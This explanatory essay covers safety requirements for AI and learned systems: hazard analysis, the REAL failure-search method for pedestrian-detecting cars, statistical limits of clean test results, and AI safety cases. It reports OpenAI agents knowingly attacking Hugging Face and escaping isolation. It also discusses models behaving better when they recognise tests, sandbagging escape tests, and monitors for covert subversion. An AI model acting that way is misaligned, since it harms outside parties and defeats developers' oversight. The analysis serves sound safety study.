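Unnecessary requirements also do harm. Each one needs a test, and a long list of instructions can make a model less likely to follow any one of them. If the hazard analysis produces a rule that the assistant must never discuss doses, the assistant will refuse to tell patients how much paracetamol they may take, and they may guess. The clinic should check every proposed restriction against a set of harmless questions before adopting it.

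None of these studies measured the most important false positives, which are requirements that a team adopted and later found useless. Developers can first check whether each proposed requirement identifies a person who would be harmed and a plausible way the harm could happen. They can then give the requirements that have both to someone with the relevant expertise.

### Who gets a say

A hazard analysis can list many stakeholders without involving any of them. Hong and colleagues included local businesses in the trail example and gave them values such as community engagement, but describe no conversation with a business owner. Arora and colleagues prompt ChatGPT to answer as a patient, a retired 65-year-old Canadian called Jane Doe. This method is quick and may remind developers of needs they had forgotten, but the answers are poor evidence of what patients want because they come from the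 same kind of source as the developers' other suggestions.

Li and colleagues tested how well such invented people stand in for real ones. GPT-4 simulated participants well when the task was choosing articles or judging email addresses, but not when it was answering moral questions. Many requirements for a medical assistant involve moral questions, such as whether it should tell a teenager's parents that their child asked about contraception. Simulated patients are therefore least reliable on the requirements where the clinic most needs to hear from real ones. Arora and colleagues themselves call medical specialists irreplaceable for judging how exercise affects a patient's blood sugar.

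Real people also disagree. The answers to Li and colleagues' test questions had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, equivalent to about 77% of people answering one way and 23% the other. This is no problem for a personal article feed, since each reader can have their own settings. But the clinic's assistant needs a single rule for when to call an ambulance, and interviewing one nurse would not reveal that another would use a different threshold. Developers should put the same borderline cases to several people, including patients, and have someone with medical responsibility settle the differences.

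### Whether a model can name its own failures

If the clinic uses the same language model to run the assistant and to list what could go wrong, the assistant and the list may have the same gaps. A model that doesn't know about an interaction between two drugs will give the wrong advice and also leave the interaction off the list of hazards.

Tetteh and colleagues tested something close to this by having their hazard tool analyse tools like itself. They had earlier derived eight principles for such tools, including that a tool should log every model call and record the model's version. The analysis covered all eight when Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 carried it out together, but only three when a weaker pair of models did.

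The models' instructions already contained the principles, but the models were not simply repeating them. In a separate comparison, the output mentioned the most hazards of this kind when the instructions contained no principles. The description of the tool may still have revealed some of the hazards. The scoring program only looked for certain wording, and it agreed rather poorly with a language model that judged the same outputs (a kappa of 0.39).

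Missing logs are also failures of the software around a model, and people have written about them at length. A current model can name well-known weaknesses of language models, such as inventing facts or flattering users, because its training data describe them. The data don't cover weaknesses that nobody has described, such as a drop in refusals after last week's fine-tuning. Naming a failure also does not prevent it. Agents at OpenAI recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical, and attacked anyway.

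Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they can share gaps in knowledge. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the hazards. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4% of the hazards. But if half of each model's misses come from gaps that all such models share, both models miss those 10% of hazards plus about 1% more by chance, for a total of about 11%. Adding more models would never bring the total below 10%.

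The clinic also needs information that didn't come from a language model, such as the pharmacist's records of past medication errors and input from the nurse. To find failures of the assistant itself, the developers have to run the exact version they plan to release and see what it does.

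## Turning observed failures into testable requirements

Running the exact version of a system before release reveals failures that no interview or hazard list contained. But when a simulated car hits a child, the developers have seen only one failure on one street. They still have to work out at which other crossings the car would fail in the same way, and what the next version must do about them. REAL, a framework that Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, gives a procedure for this.

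### Searching for failures with a grammar

The procedure begins with a grammar, a set of rules that defines the possible scenarios. In REAL, a scenario consists of an actor, an environment and a behaviour. A very small grammar might offer these options:

- Actor: adult or child
- Environment: clear weather, rain or fog
- Behaviour: crossing from the left or from the right

This grammar allows 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 scenarios, which a team could run one by one. Adding clothing, distance, speed and location produces too many combinations for that, so Bennaceur and colleagues search them with grammatical evolution. The program encodes each scenario as a list of whole numbers, and each number picks an option at the next choice in the grammar. It runs a batch of scenarios in a driving simulator and gives high scores to those that end in a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking. It then mixes and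 slightly alters the highest-scoring lists to make the next batch. Because the search favours failures, the share of failing runs does not measure how often the car would fail on a real road.

If the simulator places a pedestrian one metre in front of a moving car, no braking system could stop the car in time, so the collision shouldn't count against the system. REAL therefore passes a failing scenario to the next step only if it meets admissibility conditions, which cover physical plausibility and the circumstances in which developers intend the car to drive.

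Bennaceur and colleagues tested YOLOv5s, a small object detector trained on ordinary photographs, and varied selected factors while holding others constant.

| What they varied | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and location | 25 | The car detected both adults and children unreliably |
| Adult or child | Not stated | It consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake |
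| Distance and direction of crossing | 15 per combination and pedestrian type | It failed at short distances |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 each for adults and children | It braked late for at least one adult in bright clothing, and detection of children stayed unreliable |
| Fog at 50% of the simulator's scale | 5 per pedestrian type | It missed children every time and sometimes detected adults late |

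They treated the 50% fog as a valid test because drivers could plausibly encounter it, unlike the extreme fog, which they attributed to loose domain assumptions.

### From failures to obstacles

The next step is to group the failures and give each group a cause. REAL borrows the idea of an obstacle from an established method of modelling goals. An obstacle O is a condition that arises in a scenario D(θ) and prevents the requirement from holding:

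D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ not R

Here θ stands for the scenario's settings, such as the pedestrian's size and the weather. In the braking example, one obstacle is that the pedestrian looks too small in the camera image. That description is more useful than a list of children the system missed, because it also covers short adults and people far away, and it suggests new tests.

The second half of the formula is too strict for most learned systems. A detector is more likely to miss a small pedestrian, but even one that misses half of all children doesn't fail every time. Developers therefore need to identify each obstacle and measure its failure rate.

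Bennaceur and colleagues sorted the failures by hand into three groups: small pedestrians, poor contrast or cluttered backgrounds, and fog. They suspect that background clutter caused a failure to detect an adult at short distance. They also list left-to-right crossings among the failures, but none of the groups covers direction of crossing. A developer couldn't yet write a requirement about direction because the researchers don't explain why it would matter.

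### Repairing the system

Developers can respond to an obstacle in three ways. They can change the system, so that a new specification S′ meets the old requirement. They can change the requirement to R′, for example by promising only to slow down when the detector is unsure. Or they can state the domain assumptions more precisely, as D″, and promise nothing when they don't hold.

Four of the repairs changed the system.

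| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector, YOLOv5m | The standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | In scenarios that had always failed, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retraining on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
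| Partial braking at 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the car's late braking with the larger detector on processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so the delay could matter only if it built up over many images.

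The detector did very well in the tests after fine-tuning, but some of the improvement may come from learning how the simulator draws people, which would not help on a real street. The 1,000 fine-tuning examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator as the tests, and the original detector, which had learned from photographs, sometimes missed simulated adults too.

Cautious braking needs no retraining, but a car that brakes at 30% confidence will sometimes brake for a shadow. An earlier change to the detector and its thresholds had also increased unnecessary braking. Bennaceur and colleagues report a lower collision rate for the cautious version but not how often it braked unnecessarily, so readers can't weigh one against the other. Uber had suppressed emergency braking because of such false alarms.

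REAL links each repair to the obstacle and requirement that prompted it. The repairs themselves, fine-tuning and cautious braking, are standard techniques, and the researchers don't claim that REAL made them work better. The evaluation involved no practitioners or other stakeholders and didn't compare REAL with another procedure. The loop may never finish, since a repair for one requirement can cause a violation of another.

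### Dimensions missing from the grammar

The search can only combine options that somebody wrote into the grammar, so the small grammar above will never produce a dog. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that a falling pedestrian, a dog in the road or an encounter between a pedestrian and a cyclist would require a larger grammar. Their published software already supports pets and running pedestrians.

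Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road when Uber's car hit her. A grammar of sizes, clothes, directions and weather does not include a person pushing a bicycle. Someone has to add that case, and before the crash they would have needed to suspect that it mattered. Tools that suggest concepts or hazards can help, because each suggestion can become a new option in the grammar.

The grammar may also omit important values for the options it includes. If its only child model is 1.2 metres tall, the tests provide little evidence about how the system responds to toddlers. A team can report which combinations it ran, but even running every combination in the grammar would not cover every situation on the road.

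### Making a failure disappear on paper

The easiest repair is to change the stated conditions. If the car hits children in fog, the developers can write that it is not intended for fog, and the failure no longer violates any requirement. If they assume that nobody ever steps into the road, even a car without brakes satisfies the requirement not to hit pedestrians.

Narrowing the conditions that a requirement assumes can still fix a failure, provided something keeps the car within them. For example, a company can keep its cars in the garage on foggy days. But assuming that all pedestrians are taller than 1.5 metres would only shift the blame for hitting a child, because the company cannot keep children off the streets.

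If conditions can change during a journey, a car needs a detector for conditions its driving system was not designed for. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025), a report on safety engineering with learned components, gives the example of a driving system meant only for motorways, daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but the car may depend on its cameras to detect fog. If a learned model interprets the images, the detector makes mistakes too.

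Suppose 2% of a million journeys run into fog beyond the stated limit, and the fog detector recognises 95% of those cases. In the remaining 1,000 journeys, the car drives on without detecting the fog. The car may also be worst at detecting pedestrians on these journeys, since the fog and pedestrian detectors use the same cameras. Making the fog detector more sensitive reduces the misses but stops more cars in harmless mist. A car that detects fog on a motorway also still has to get somewhere safe, which requires another specification and another set of tests.

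REAL's admissibility conditions carry the same risk earlier, because they exclude failures before anyone analyses them. In the braking study, Bennaceur and colleagues made the harder choice to keep the 50% fog in scope and repair the detector. They also proposed explicit visibility limits, but did not test how the car would recognise them. A team under pressure to release could settle the admissibility conditions before the search starts, record every failure it discards, and have people outside the team review that record.

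### How safety engineers specify learned components

Safety engineers have long broken a requirement for a whole vehicle into requirements for its parts. This is difficult when a part learns from examples. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the available methods and describes two guides from the University of York. SACE covers a whole autonomous system in eight stages, one of which concerns safe operation outside the defined conditions. AMLAS covers a single learned component in six stages. Neither explains in detail how to write a good safety requirement for a learned component, judge one, or show that it follows from the higher-level requirement.

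One proposal in the survey is partial specification. Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, but engineers can state some properties a pedestrian must have, such as how the limbs are arranged. Another proposal uses people as the standard. If a human driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the detector should too. This gives a usable test oracle, though matching a human driver in fog may not be good enough for a car that could carry better sensors.

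Training data need requirements too. Under AMLAS, teams assess whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but they can't call data complete without something to compare them with. Labels are also less reliable than they look. In one experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

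The survey also warns against using recall, the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds, as a measure of safety. Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 15 of 150 camera images over five seconds both have a recall of 90%. If one misses every tenth image, the misses hardly delay braking. If the other misses the last 15 in a row, a car at 50 km/h travels almost seven metres without detecting the pedestrian. A safety requirement should therefore limit consecutive misses or measure whether the car stops in time.

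The National Academies recommend dividing the conditions in which a system is meant to operate into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a self-driving car turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario and learned component, engineers specify how much training data they need and how the data must vary. They set stricter error limits where a mistake would do more harm. These limits prevent training from improving average performance by making performance worse in rare situations. Each component must also estimate its own uncertainty, so that the car can slow down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

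A separate team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. The National Academies also suggest having several teams develop the requirements independently, and regard close agreement as a good sign. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the teams learned from the same accident reports. The catalogue is supposed to be exhaustive, but in the same report the National Academies expect cars to encounter kinds of objects that nobody anticipated. They therefore call for detectors of novel objects and a process for collecting data and retraining after each discovery.

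Engineers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they already know about. They have to assume that future ones will be similar, and according to a National Academies report, nobody can check this before deployment. The report concludes that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems.

### From a finding to a release condition

A finding such as "the car fails to detect children" becomes a release condition once the team specifies a measurable property, a population of inputs, a threshold, and a consequence for failing to meet it. The examples below are invented.

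| Part | Braking system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The car stops before it reaches a child who is visible from 25 metres | The agent changes nothing outside the project it was given |
| Population | Crossings drawn at random from a stated mix of children, clothing, directions and weather | A stated mix of tasks, half of them impossible without leaving the project |
| Threshold | No collision in 3,000 runs | No violation in 3,000 runs |
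| Consequence | The version does not ship | The agent stays in the test environment |

A testable requirement needs a defined population of test cases, a threshold for passing, and a consequence for failing. Without a defined population, a team testing a self-driving car could pass by choosing easy crossings. The testers' unease about GPT-4o had no threshold or consequence attached. The team should also pair each requirement with one that limits the opposite error, such as unnecessary braking or refusing harmless tasks.

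Published rules often contain only some of the four parts. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying models with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The consequence is clear, but "sufficiently minimized" is not a threshold that a tester could apply. An internal group advises on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

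By December 2026, OpenAI was proposing that all companies prove their safeguards adequate before a model crosses a set capability limit. It suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the company's published perplexity values, because they come from internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

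### What a clean test result proves

A threshold of no failures sounds strict, but its strength depends on the number of tests. As with omissions from a prompt, a failure of probability p stays hidden through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

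p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about once in 20 attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to establish that.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 25 | 11% | 110,000 |
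| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first two rows, which are relevant to the REAL experiments, use the exact formula because 3/n is too high for small samples. If the perfect braking in fog came from five runs, as in the earlier fog test, the real failure rate in the simulator could be as high as 45%. The two collisions in 25 runs with cautious braking are compatible with a failure rate of up to 23%.

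A team that demands fewer than one failure in a million uses would need three million tests in a row without a failure. At ten seconds per run, that is nearly a year of simulation on one machine.

Repeating a failed test also weakens the bound. Suppose a team's system fails 1% of the time, and each repair changes which inputs it fails on but not how many. Each new version has about a 5% chance of passing 300 new tests. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 51%. A release condition should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more tests after each failure. Reusing the same 300 inputs would be worse, because the team would be repairing the cases it tests.

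The formula also assumes the tests are independent. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and every repetition of a scenario ends the same way, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. The same problem arises when a language model is tested on slightly reworded versions of one harmful request.

The bound's most serious weakness is that it applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose that a detector never finds a child in fog, that children crossing in fog make up 2% of real use, and that all 300 tests took place in clear weather. The detector passes with a bound of 1%, yet it fails 20,000 times in a million crossings. More tests in clear weather would lower the bound but not the actual failure rate.

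Testing the difficult case separately is more informative. If the car passes 300 independent tests with children in fog, the upper bound on the failure rate for those crossings is 1%. Since those crossings make up 2% of use, failures in them would be at most 0.02% of all crossings, or 200 in a million. This calculation still depends on the 2% figure being accurate and on simulated fog resembling real fog.

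A language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which is another way tests can differ from use. OpenAI wants developers to track this and to set thresholds that block a training run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model recognises every test, even many clean results provide little evidence of how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real.

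### Safety cases and their assumptions

Test results depend on so many assumptions that engineers in aviation and nuclear power set these assumptions out in a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument tied to a given operational context. Engineers would have to defend assumptions like these in a safety case for the braking system.

| Assumption | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
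|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians are visible from 25 metres | Visibility records for the region | A journey in thicker fog |
| The car recognises fog beyond its limit | Road tests on foggy days | A missed warning |
| The simulator resembles the road | The same crossings on a test track | Different results on the track |
| The tyres provide enough grip | Braking tests on wet roads | Ice |

The list shows what to monitor after release and which events should lead developers to revisit the argument. It also shows how small doubts add up. If each of the four assumptions has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. The list still omits any assumption that nobody thought of, and a tidy argument may make readers less likely to look for one.

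OpenAI adopted the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

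The documentation covers the training itself, the isolation of the model and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review works. A member of another team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

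Some of the rules come close to release conditions. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. Under this rule, the agents' first escape in the summer of 2026 would have called into question the assumption that isolation works.

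The guidelines have a large gap because they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument about a training run does not meet that description, since a model that is safe to train in isolation may be unsafe on a customer's computer, where it is no longer isolated.

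OpenAI has since extended its safety reviews. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company now wants to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, which tests the isolation it previously assumed. If the models don't try hard, their failure to get out is only weak evidence that the isolation works.

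The people who write, review and veto these safety cases all work for OpenAI. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less access than Sam Altman promised. In September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Outsiders who see only what each evaluation is thought to need may miss evidence against an assumption that nobody has questioned.

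One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion (working covertly against the developers), that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors catch a share d of all attempts and report none in n independent sessions, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is about

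3/(n · d)

With 300,000 sessions and perfect monitors, the bound is one attempt in 100,000 sessions. If the monitors catch half of the attempts, the bound doubles to one in 50,000, and if they catch none, the clean record provides no bound. Apollo will publish its conclusions along with the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.
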